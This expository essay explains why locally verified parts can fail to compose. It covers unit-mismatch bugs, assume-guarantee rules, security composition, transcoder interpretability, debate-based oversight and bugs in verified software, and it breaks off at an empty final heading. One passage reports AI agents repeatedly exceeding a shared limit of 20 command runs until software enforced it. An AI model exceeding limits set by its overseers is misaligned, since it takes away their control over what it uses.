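# When locally verified pieces of an explanation fail to add up to a valid whole

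## What it means to check an explanation piece by piece

Checking an explanation piece by piece means examining its parts separately and then inferring something about the whole. People do this when something is too large to understand all at once. Engineers test a program one function at a time, referees go through a proof section by section, and researchers study a neural network layer by layer. Computer scientists have long asked when this inference is valid, mostly for software. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because nobody can follow the full computation inside a large language model and few people have time to read everything such models write. The inference can fail even when every part has passed a careful check.

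A program that lands a drone might have two functions. The first reads a sensor and returns the drone's height above the ground in metres. When a tester hovers the drone at 9 metres, it returns 9. The second takes a height in feet and switches off the motors if that height is below 10. When the tester enters 12, the motors stay on, and when the tester enters 9, they stop. Both functions do what their programmers intended. But if someone feeds the output of the first into the second, the motors will switch off as soon as the drone sinks below 10 metres, which is about 33 feet. The program runs without an error because both heights are stored as plain numbers, with no units attached.

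The example has four elements: parts, local checks, a global claim and a composition rule. The parts are the two functions. A local check is a test or proof that concerns one part, such as the hover at 9 metres. The global claim is what the local checks are meant to support about the whole, here that the motors run until the drone is within 10 feet of the ground. The composition rule is the principle that justifies inferring the claim from the checks. For the drone, the rule is roughly that if the first function returns the right height, and the second decides correctly for any height, then the two together decide correctly. That rule holds only if both functions use the same unit, and neither test could have revealed that they do not, because the mismatch is between the two functions and each test concerns only one.

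NASA lost a spacecraft in September 1999 because two programs used different units. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software recorded the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, while the navigation software that read the file expected newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The errors built up over the nine-month journey, and the orbiter arrived about 170 kilometres lower than planned. An interface document required metric units, but the ground software did not follow it, and the board found that nobody appeared to have tested that software from end to end. A proper local check against the document would have exposed the fault, whereas the drone's fault could be found only by comparing the two specifications.

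Composition rules often go unstated. *Eureka* (2026), a design for teams of AI agents that do scientific research, states its rule as an explicit assumption: if every subtask meets its own requirements, and a separate check accepts how the results fit together, the parent task meets its requirements. The paper calls this "one of the easiest conditions to omit in an engineering implementation". Some early safety arguments also omitted such a rule. Their diagrams split a claim into subclaims but showed only how the writers had organised their material. The stricter reading in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on such arguments, requires writers to show that the subclaims entail the parent claim and to add a "side claim" that states what the step depends on.

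Written reasoning can also reach a wrong answer through well-supported steps. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which film had the earlier-born director, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly identified both directors, gave their birth years as 1960 and 1926, and noted that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier. It then wrongly answered *Please Give*, even though the documents supplied supported every step.

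Across 2,598 responses from three fairly small open models, human annotators found 145 in which each step had support but the reasoning either pursued the wrong question or failed to establish the answer given. That is 7.0% of the responses whose steps all passed, and 46.3% of those that failed as a whole. Common automatic tools, which compare claims with the evidence, mostly missed these cases. When the tools were set to flag at most 5% of good responses, the best one caught 11.0% of the 145, compared with 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. A judge model that looked only at whether the reasoning established the answer caught 56.5% of the cases like the *Moonstruck* one. Larger models may well make these errors less often, but even then, checking the steps better does little to catch an error between the last step and the answer.

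### Accepting a false whole, or failing to establish a true one

A checking method is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it can accept every true claim in the class considered. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, warns that the two words swap meanings when people change what they want to accept. Suppose a bank blocks a traveller's honest purchase. If the aim is to stop fraud, the bank's method is incomplete, since it rejects something harmless. If the aim is to let customers spend their own money, the same method is unsound. Here the aim is always to accept true claims, so the words keep the same meanings throughout.

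Neither soundness nor completeness is enough on its own, since a method that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. By Rice's theorem, no general method can be both sound and complete for sufficiently interesting properties of programs. Meyer thinks engineers should usually give up some completeness, because a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, but he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that produces too many false alarms.

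The drone tests led to the acceptance of a false whole. The opposite failure, rejecting a true one, is easy to mistake for it. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives an example. A function called Abs returns the absolute value of a number. Its specification requires only that the result be at least zero, and the verifier proves that the code meets this requirement. A second piece of code calls Abs on 3 and asserts that the result is 3. The assertion is true, but the verifier rejects it because, when it checks one piece of code, it relies only on the specifications of the others. A function that always returned 0 would meet the same specification, and for that function the assertion would be false. Once the programmer adds to the specification that a non-negative input is returned unchanged, the proof succeeds with no change to the code of Abs.

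So a failed proof does not show that the claim is false, and a conclusion can still be correct despite a faulty step. Chu and colleagues also found 371 responses that contained at least one unsupported step but whose reasoning still addressed the question and led to the answer given. Their totals imply that at least 172 of those answers were correct. A checker that rejected every response with a bad step would reject these too. That is reasonable for someone who needs to rely on the reasoning, but someone who only wants the answer would lose the correct ones.

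### Three practices that depend on local checks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a neural network computes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from a running total, called the residual stream, and adding their results back to it. Every later layer can then read what a layer has added. If h is the stream on entering a layer, attention turns it into h′ = h + Attention(h),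 and the MLP turns that into h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLPs are the hard part to interpret because a single unit, or neuron, often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activations (its internal numbers on a given input) that they interpret as representing something, such as a place or a medical condition. One tool for finding features is the transcoder, a sparse, more readable network that researchers train to imitate an MLP. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes how it works. The transcoder takes the same input as the MLP and computes a value for each of many features. Training pushes most of these values to zero on any one input, and the transcoder uses the few that remain to reconstruct what the MLP would have added to the stream. A per-layer transcoder imitates the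 MLP of one layer, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers as well. Researchers who replace every MLP with transcoders get a replacement model. The local check is how well the transcoders reproduce the MLPs, and the global claim is that an account of the replacement model, such as a graph of how its features influence one another, is also an account of the original.

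In oversight by decomposition, a judge who cannot assess a hard claim directly instead assesses subclaims, the smaller statements that someone has broken it into. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program, written by one AI system and criticised by another. The critic objects to one function, the author defends it by citing a library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version of the library is installed. A human can quickly check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

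The saving is large because splitting each claim into q subclaims, d levels deep, produces q^d statements at the bottom. Ten subclaims at each of six levels make a million. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has both sides accept in advance a simple procedure for deciding whether each split is legitimate, and a debater who proposes an illegitimate split loses at once. This procedure serves as a composition rule. In debate, completeness means that an honest player with a true claim can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately give this up for some true claims. Their protocol rejects a claim if every practical argument for it is too sensitive to the exact probabilities of its subclaims.

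The oldest of the three practices is modular formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that each component of a system meets its specification. The specification, or contract, states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The Dafny guide gives the example of a function that takes x and y and returns x + y and x − y, with the guarantee that the first result is larger than x and the second is smaller than x. The verifier rejects this function because y might be zero or negative. If the contract also assumes that y is positive, the proof succeeds, but any code that calls the function must then establish that y is positive. Rules for assume-guarantee reasoning give the conditions under which many such proofs together prove something about the whole system.

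### Where a composition rule can fail

The missing premise takes many forms. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system where AI agents write long mathematical proofs in sections and additional reviewers read the finished proof as a single argument. Sections that each look plausible may still fail together because one relies on another under the wrong assumptions, a definition changes along the way, a case is left out, or the proof ends by establishing something other than the theorem. Reviewers can find most of these faults by asking a few questions.

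A check on one part of an explanation may not test it under the conditions it meets in the whole. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on activations from the original model. In the replacement model, the same transcoders receive activations that earlier transcoders have already altered, a kind of input they weren't trained on. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text. The disagreement also comes from small errors that each transcoder makes even on familiar inputs, which the researchers note can compound from layer to layer.

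We therefore also have to ask whether errors stay small when the pieces are combined. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part had seven components, and all of them had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. The calculation treats the components as independent, and an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim could do better. But a full safety case has far more than seven components.

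Some properties can hold for every part of an explanation but not for the whole, even when no part contains an error. Two numbers can each be below ten, for example, while their sum is not. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports a case in which three AI agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for every run it made, yet the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded it in four out of five. They stayed within the limit only when the surrounding software kept the count and blocked the twenty-first run. Five trials on one task are weak evidence of how often agents exceed such limits, but however often it happens, showing that each run is justified does not show that the total is at most 20.

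Each piece of an explanation can also fit its neighbours while the whole is inconsistent. Heng imagines three agents who record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches. The agents using millimetres and inches convert by a factor of 25 instead of 25.4, but they can still convert a length back and forth and always recover the original number. The error shows up when the length is converted around all three, because 1 metre becomes 1,000 millimetres, then 40 inches, then 1.016 metres. Checking pairs is enough when the connections between the parts form a tree, but it can miss a contradiction when they form a loop.

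Checking an explanation piece by piece also depends on having divided the whole in the right places. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that descriptions of badly chosen parts can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative". A network's layers are the obvious parts to use, but they reflect how engineers built the network, and a meaningful step of the computation may not begin and end at a layer boundary. Features are meant to be better units, but the evidence on them is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the features active in late layers closely matched single MLP neurons. Only those features corresponded stably to something in the underlying MLP. The others varied more between training runs,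 so two researchers training transcoders on the same model could get partly different lists of parts to check.

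## Contracts between components: when separate proofs add up

Separate proofs can add up to a proof about the whole, and computer scientists have worked out quite precisely when they do. The simplest case is a program that runs one function and then another. A programmer gives each function a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which will then be true when it finishes. The notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true when the code S starts, Q is true whenever S finishes. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give the standard rule for running S₁ and then S₂. To prove that the pair leads from P to Q, it is enough to prove five premises:

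P ⇒ P₁,  {P₁} S₁ {Q₁},  Q₁ ⇒ P₂,  {P₂} S₂ {Q₂},  Q₂ ⇒ Q

The arrow means "implies". The two premises with braces are local checks, because each concerns one function. Q₁ ⇒ P₂ connects the functions by requiring that whatever S₁ establishes is enough for S₂ to work. The outer two premises connect the functions to the claim about the whole program.

In the drone program described earlier, one function reads the sensor and stores a height h, and another uses h to decide whether to stop the motors.

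| Premise | In the drone program | True? |
|---|---|---|
| P ⇒ P₁ | If the drone is flying with a working sensor, the sensor works | Yes |
| {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} | With a working sensor, the sensor function sets h to the height in metres | Yes |
| Q₁ ⇒ P₂ | If h is the height in metres, h is the height in feet | No |
| {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} | If h is the height in feet, the motor function stops the motors only below 10 feet | Yes |
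| Q₂ ⇒ Q | If the motors stop only below 10 feet, they run until the drone is within 10 feet of the ground | Yes |

This proof fails at the middle row, even though both functions are correct. Adding a function that divides h by 0.3048 fixes the program. Its precondition is that h is the height in metres and its postcondition is that h is the height in feet, so it fits between the other two. At 9 metres the motor function now receives about 29.5, and the motors keep running.

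The rule covers only what is true when a program finishes, so a function that loops forever satisfies {P} S {Q} for every Q. The proof that the drone's motors never stop too early would still hold if they never stopped at all.

### Assumptions that somebody has to discharge

In most large systems the components run at the same time, so a condition on how each one starts is not enough. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, one component reads a value while another is still writing it. Unless both follow a protocol the whole time, the first may get an arbitrary result, perhaps not even a value of the right type. The contract for such a component therefore needs an assumption about how its environment, which includes all the other components, behaves over time.

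*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the modern definition. A behaviour is one complete possible history of the system, and a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. Outside A, the component may do anything, so all behaviours outside A can conveniently be added to G without changing which components meet the contract. With these added, one contract refines another if its A contains the other's A and its G is contained in the other's G, so an engineer can safely swap in a component that assumes less and guarantees more.

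When several components run together, the combined guarantee is the intersection of their guarantees. The combined assumption consists of the behaviours that satisfy every component's assumption, plus those that the combined guarantee rules out. If the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, this set contains every behaviour, so no assumptions remain for the combined system. Engineers call this discharging the assumptions.

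The basic assume-guarantee rule does this in one direction. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) states it for two systems, s₁ and s₂, and two properties, p₁ and p₂. If s₁ satisfies p₁, and s₂ satisfies p₂ whenever p₁ holds, then s₁ and s₂ together satisfy both properties. The proof about s₂ assumes p₁, which the proof about s₁ establishes without any assumptions of its own. If s₁ satisfied p₁ only when some further property p₃ held, the conclusion would also have to assume p₃, or the rule would be unsound.

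It is easy to drop an assumption by mistake because the local proof looks the same either way. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a small model of a resource manager, a program that takes part in a shared transaction and can commit or abort it. If no resource manager ever aborts, one can prove that the outcomes stay consistent. The paper makes that assumption only for demonstration. Real resource managers do abort, so the proof, though valid, does not apply to a real system. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because nobody had verified an assumption about units.

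Including an assumption in a component's contract does not make it true. Abadi and Lamport consider a keyboard program that works only if the user presses one key at a time. Its contract can include that as an assumption, but no program could implement a contract that required it, because the program can't control what the user presses.

Verifying components separately can take much less work than verifying them together. Ten components with 100 possible states each have 1,000 states to examine separately but up to 10^20 in combination. *Towards composable proofs of cache coherence protocols* (2026) applies this approach to the protocols that stop processors from using out-of-date copies of shared memory. It verifies two simpler protocols, MI and SI, separately, and then proves that the standard MSI protocol behaves as their combination. This second proof serves as the joining premise. Earlier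 proofs needed between several dozen and hundreds of invariants, which are statements that stay true at every step. The new proof needs only a small set, each concerning a single cache and the memory above it, and the proof checker Lean 4 accepts the whole proof.

An assumption is most useful when it is much simpler than the component it describes. Abadi and Lamport (1995) show this in *Conjoining Specifications* with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and another subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from a = 10 and b = 6, a becomes 4, b becomes 2, and then a becomes 4 − 2 = 2, so both numbers equal the greatest common divisor, 2.

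Suppose an engineer replaces the process for a with a version that copies b into a private variable and then subtracts the copy. On its own, this version is wrong, because if b changed from 6 to 3 just after the copying, it would subtract 6 where the original would subtract 3. To be correct, it needs to assume only that the process for b never changes b while a is larger. This holds in the original program, where b changes only while b is larger.

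### When each component relies on the other

The engineer may want to change the process for b in the same way. That process will then be correct only if a never changes while b is larger. The proof about each process now assumes that the other process behaves well. Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper states the general pattern as a Composition Principle with three conditions: each component meets its own contract, the outside environment together with all the guarantees implies every assumption, and the guarantees together imply the global claim. The reasoning is circular because the assumptions depend on the guarantees and each guarantee depends on an assumption.

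Without some restriction, this argument can prove anything. Maier's counterexample takes two systems with unconstrained behavior and makes p₁ and p₂ the same property p. Each local check then amounts to "if p holds, p holds", which is true of any system. By the circular rule, it would follow that p holds, although nobody has established anything about either system.

The rule does work for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper considers two processes. One repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. The process for c guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the process for d guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, because a safety property can fail only at a particular moment. If either variable ever changed, there would be a first moment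 at which one did. The process responsible would then have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its local proof rules out.

The same argument can be written as an induction over time. Both variables are 0 at the start. If both have been 0 up to step n, both local proofs apply, and so both are 0 at step n + 1. Each proof's assumption always concerns an earlier time than the guarantee it supports, so the reasoning is not circular. Abadi and Lamport trace the idea to a proof rule that Misra and Chandy published in 1981 for processes that communicate by sending messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses induction on the number of messages sent instead of the number of steps.

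For this to work, the contract has to state the timing correctly. In 1993, Abadi and Lamport used the obvious form, "if the environment satisfies E, the component satisfies M". They later pointed out that this allows a component to violate M as long as the environment violates E afterwards. Two components could then both break their guarantees without breaching their contracts, because each one's assumption also fails. In 1995, Abadi and Lamport replaced this form with a stronger condition, that M must stay true at least one step longer than E.

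The argument fails for liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Suppose the same two copying processes have different contracts. The process for c guarantees that c eventually becomes 1, assuming that d eventually becomes 1, and the process for d guarantees the same with c and d swapped. Each process meets its contract, but when they run together they copy 0 back and forth forever, so neither variable becomes 1. Similarly, a buyer who promises to pay once the goods arrive and a seller who promises to ship once the money arrives can both keep their promises without ever making the exchange.

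There is no first moment at which a process breaks its guarantee here, because at every step c could still become 1 later. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". The set-based definition of contracts also gives the right answer in this case, since the intersection of the two guarantees contains the behaviours in which both variables become 1 and those in which neither does. The argument about the first moment of failure excludes "neither" for safety properties, but excluding it for liveness properties requires something else.

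One remedy is a deadline, because a missed deadline happens at a definite time. Suppose the contracts require c and d to be 1 by step 10. Up to step 9, no process has missed the deadline, so under the stronger 1995 reading, c must be 1 at step 10 whatever d does at that step. The process that only copies zeros now fails its own local check. Where there is no deadline, Misra and colleagues prove liveness much as programmers prove that a loop terminates, which usually means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

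Contracts need some liveness properties, since a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The main theorem of the 1993 paper allows liveness in the guarantees and requires only the assumptions about the environment to be safety properties. For instance, a server can guarantee that it eventually answers every request, assuming that its clients never send a malformed one. Tsay later gave rules that allow liveness in the assumptions as well.

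### Valid arguments that a circular rule has to reject

Every sound circular rule needs a side condition, an extra requirement that excludes cases like the two unrestricted systems above. Maier proved that, under fairly general conditions, no side condition can exclude all the bad cases without also excluding some good ones.

The theorem is that no compositional circular assume-guarantee rule is both sound and complete if the range of possible systems and properties contains a fork of infinite width. A rule is circular if its premises alone do not always imply its conclusion. It is compositional if no premise mentions the two systems in combination and the side condition uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine finitely many smaller conditions, each involving at most one of the systems. It is complete if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are both true. A fork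 of infinite width is an infinite family in which every two different members have the same overlap, and that overlap is itself a member. Standard models, in which a system is a set of event sequences, contain such a family whenever there are at least two kinds of event.

In a small example that contains most of the proof, each of many systems may stay silent or send its own code number. Two systems running together can do only what both allow, so a pair with different codes stays silent, while a pair with the same code may send it. The property to prove is silence, which serves as both p₁ and p₂. The local checks pass for every pair, because each only requires a system to be silent if it is silent. The side condition alone must therefore accept every pair with different codes and reject every pair with the same code.

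Suppose the side condition consists of three yes-or-no questions about s₁ and any number about s₂. Three answers sort systems into at most eight groups, so among nine systems at least two get the same answers, say those with codes 4 and 7. Completeness requires the condition to accept 4 paired with 7, and soundness requires it to reject 7 paired with 7. But both pairs have the same s₂ and the same answers about s₁, so the condition must give them the same verdict. More questions don't remove the contradiction, because with r questions about s₁, 2^r + 1 systems are enough to produce it, and an infinite family always has that many.

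Such a rule can still be sound, but someone who uses it will sometimes fail to prove a true claim even when every local check has passed. Maier shows that this applies to published rules, including one for Moore machines, a standard model of circuits. A side condition that covers both systems at once can avoid the problem, but it brings back some of the work that dividing the proof was meant to avoid.

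Another way out is to let the person writing the proof add statements of their own. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) found several existing rules incomplete and derived a circular rule that is both sound and complete. The added statements, called auxiliary assertions, need only describe the interface between the components. In the example with codes, the prover could add "this system sends nothing but 4" and "that system sends nothing but 7". Each concerns one system, and together they imply silence. The rule does not contradict Maier's theorem, which assumes that the statements in the premises are given, because here the prover chooses them. But the prover must find good assertions, and for a large system that can be most of the work.

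### Secure parts that leak when connected

All the rules so far concern properties that can be checked one behaviour at a time. Some important properties can't be checked this way, and they can hold for every component but fail for the whole. The best-known example is noninterference, from computer security, which requires that the actions of people with access to secrets (high users) don't affect what people without access (low users) can observe. In its original form, for systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs, the test is to delete all the high users' inputs and see whether the low users' view stays the same. Many real systems are less predictable, so researchers generalised the idea. A system is deducibility secure if nothing a low user might see can rule out any possible sequence of high inputs.

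The security researcher Daryl McCullough examined whether such properties survive composition in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report he co-wrote for the US Air Force, gives a counterexample with two systems, A and B. System A receives any number of secret inputs and emits any number of secret outputs. At some point it emits a public signal, "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on how many secret events came before. A low user who sees "even" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A could always have emitted one more secret output, which would have changed the total. System B is the same except that it receives "stop" as an input. Both systems are deducibility secure.

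When the two systems are connected, A's secret outputs and its "stop" signal go to B, and B's secret outputs go to A. Each secret signal between them counts once in A's total and once in B's. If they exchange three signals and nothing arrives from outside, both emit "odd". If one secret input also reaches A from outside, A counts four and emits "even", while B still emits "odd". A low user who sees two different words knows that a high user has done something. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

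In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain how such requirements differ from ordinary properties. They call one execution of a system a trace. An ordinary property, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file", is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. Noninterference is instead a hyperproperty, a set of acceptable sets of traces, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system has. Requiring an average response time below one second over all executions is also a hyperproperty, since a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast.

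The difference matters because combining systems usually removes behaviours. In the models that Maier and others use, two systems running together have only the behaviours that both allow. This cannot break an ordinary property, because every remaining behaviour was already acceptable, but it can break a hyperproperty that requires certain behaviours to exist. System A is secure because, for any secret input, there is an innocent alternative in which A emits one more secret output. Once A is connected to B, that extra output also changes B's count, so the innocent alternative no longer produces the same public signals.

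Refinement has the same problem. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Refining the system so that it always outputs the secret bit only removes behaviours, but the system now reveals the secret. Some hyperproperties do survive refinement. Observational determinism, for example, requires that if two executions start out looking the same to a low user, they continue to look the same. Only a pair of executions that come to look different can violate it, and removing executions cannot create such a pair.

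McCullough's own solution, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was to require each component to have a stronger property called restrictiveness. Connecting any collection of restrictive systems produces a restrictive system. Brackin and colleagues define the property for machines that can accept any input at any time. Two states of a machine are equivalent if they differ only in secret information. Equivalent states must respond equivalently to equivalent inputs, produce equivalent outputs, and lead to equivalent states. In particular, a secret input must leave the public part of the state unchanged.

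System B fails this test. A secret input followed immediately by "stop" changes the word that B emits, and B cannot emit a compensating secret output in between. The proof that restrictiveness composes follows signals across the connection between two restrictive components. If the first component starts from either of two equivalent states, it can send the second signals that look the same to a low user. The second then ends in equivalent states too, so the equivalence holds for the pair. The drawback is that the test rejects some components, including B, that are secure on their own.

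Others kept a weaker requirement and instead limited how components could be connected. In the odd-and-even example, secret signals flow in both directions, which is called feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a way to connect systems that preserves it even with feedback. McLean (1994) proposed separability, which requires secret and public activity to be independent of each other. Separability is simpler than restrictiveness and also composes, but few useful systems can satisfy it.

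These results looked unrelated until Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derived many of them from a single lemma. The lemma combines the behaviours of two components like the two sides of a zip. To show that a low user cannot detect a secret event, one adds or removes that event on one side and then adjusts later events so that the result is again a possible behaviour. The two sides still fit together if the adjustments on one side don't disturb the other, or disturb it only in ways it can adjust to. This is much easier to ensure without feedback, because disturbances then travel in only one direction. With feedback, each component has to satisfy further conditions.

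Mantel also used the lemma to find a requirement weaker than forward correctability, which another researcher had described as the weakest composable property of its kind. A weaker requirement accepts more components and is generally easier to prove. A program that handles secrets but takes part in no event that a low user can see needs hardly any proof, because it satisfies most of these security properties automatically, even if it is malicious. Designers can therefore concentrate their proofs on the components that handle both secret and public events, and keep the number of such components small.

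## What verified software shows about faults between components

A composition rule helps only if someone can write contracts that satisfy it. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contains 400 programs in Dafny, the language whose verifier rejected the true assertion about Abs. Each program has two to five functions, and the calls between them never form a loop. In 300 programs the functions form a chain, each working on the previous one's output, and in the other 100 the connections branch or merge.

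In a preprint of the same work, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report building the chains by joining Python functions from a collection of programming puzzles and keeping the combinations that passed tests. The model Claude 4 Sonnet then translated these into Dafny, revising each program up to ten times in response to the verifier's error messages. The 1,200 attempts produced 564 verified programs, of which the researchers kept 300. To test a model, they deleted the contracts from every function and asked the model to write them again. The model succeeds if the verifier accepts the whole program.

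Models almost always failed on the chains. In the conference version, the strongest model succeeded on 2% of them within eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, models had passed the verifier more than 58% of the time. The preprint, which covers only chains, tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote syntactically correct contracts for 99% of the programs, but its contracts verified for only 7%. The preprint gives an average verification rate of 3.69%, but the scores it lists for individual models average about 1.3%.

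These failures left valid programs unproven. Every program had passed the verifier before the researchers deleted its contracts, so suitable contracts existed each time, and the verifier accepted no false claims. The opposite mistake is possible in principle. A model could satisfy the verifier with contracts that guarantee very little, and the preprint would still score this as a success because it counts only whether the verifier accepts the contracts.

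The researchers sorted 900 of the failures by cause and called the largest group, 39.2%, specification fragility. In one program, the function digitSum adds up the digits of a number, so 47 gives 11. A model left out the postcondition that the result is at least zero. The next function required a non-negative input. The results of digitSum always met that precondition (P₂), but its stated postcondition (Q₁) did not guarantee this, so Q₁ ⇒ P₂ did not hold.

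In another 21.7% of failures, the model's annotations contradicted the code or themselves. One included the assertion that 0 ≥ 1. In 14.1%, an induction failed, for instance because a loop did not preserve its stated invariant. The remaining quarter were mostly syntax errors and timeouts.

Only the first group is specific to the boundaries between functions, since the other mistakes can also make a proof about a single function fail. Some drop in the score is also expected, because a model that handled each function correctly 58% of the time, independently, would handle three in a row about 20% of the time. The best model's 2% is far lower, but DafnyCOMP uses harder functions than the earlier benchmarks and sets a different task, so the difference does not measure the effect of composition alone.

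When Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet worked piece by piece with error messages and produced verified programs in 47% of attempts. It restored the contracts of only 3.3% of the finished programs in eight separate attempts. The two tasks differ, but feedback from the verifier probably explains much of the gap. This counts against their view that the failures come from the architecture of current models.

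Newer models do much better on related tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model score on DafnyBench, which asks models to restore missing proof hints, has risen from about 68% to about 89%. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested models on 250 competition problems that required both code and proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt, while a system that fed back the verifier's errors over up to 20 attempts solved 56.4%. They did not run this system on DafnyCOMP, so the published DafnyCOMP scores may be well out of date.

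### Bugs where the proof stops

When a verifier accepts part of a system, people can wrongly conclude that the whole system is correct. The classic evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), who spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These three research systems keep copies of data on several servers and come with machine-checked proofs. The team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

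Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on each network read returning a complete request, and it crashed trying to interpret a partial one, which an operating system may return. Chapar used an algorithm that requires a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply but not the message it answered.

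One crash happened inside code generated from a verified function, whose proof was valid but did not cover memory use. The function called itself once for each entry missing from another server's log, so the program ran out of stack memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

The bugs in the tools were potentially worse, because they could undermine any proof. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that counted errors. If the prover had crashed, that line showed no errors, and the notice of the crash came after it. The build program then treated everything as verified, even code that asserted "false".

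For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, protocols are hard to implement, so it is impressive that a long search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. The researchers also built tests aimed only at the parts outside the proofs, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs found in the verified systems.

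AI agents now write verified software, but testers still find bugs in code the proofs don't cover. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which a Claude agent ran the code, with the theorems removed, on altered inputs more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program then reads far more data into them.

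Cryptographic libraries show a similar pattern, although a developer and a security firm disagree about how far it goes. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by a developer of the HACL* and libcrux libraries, reports that most of the bugs HACL* users found were in small pieces of unverified connecting code. In February 2026 Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The security firm Symbolic Software disputed this the same month in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). Its researcher Nadim Kobeissi later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, and *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) places nine of them in unverified code. One mixed up the order of bytes and caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal.

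### When a proof checker has parts that disagree

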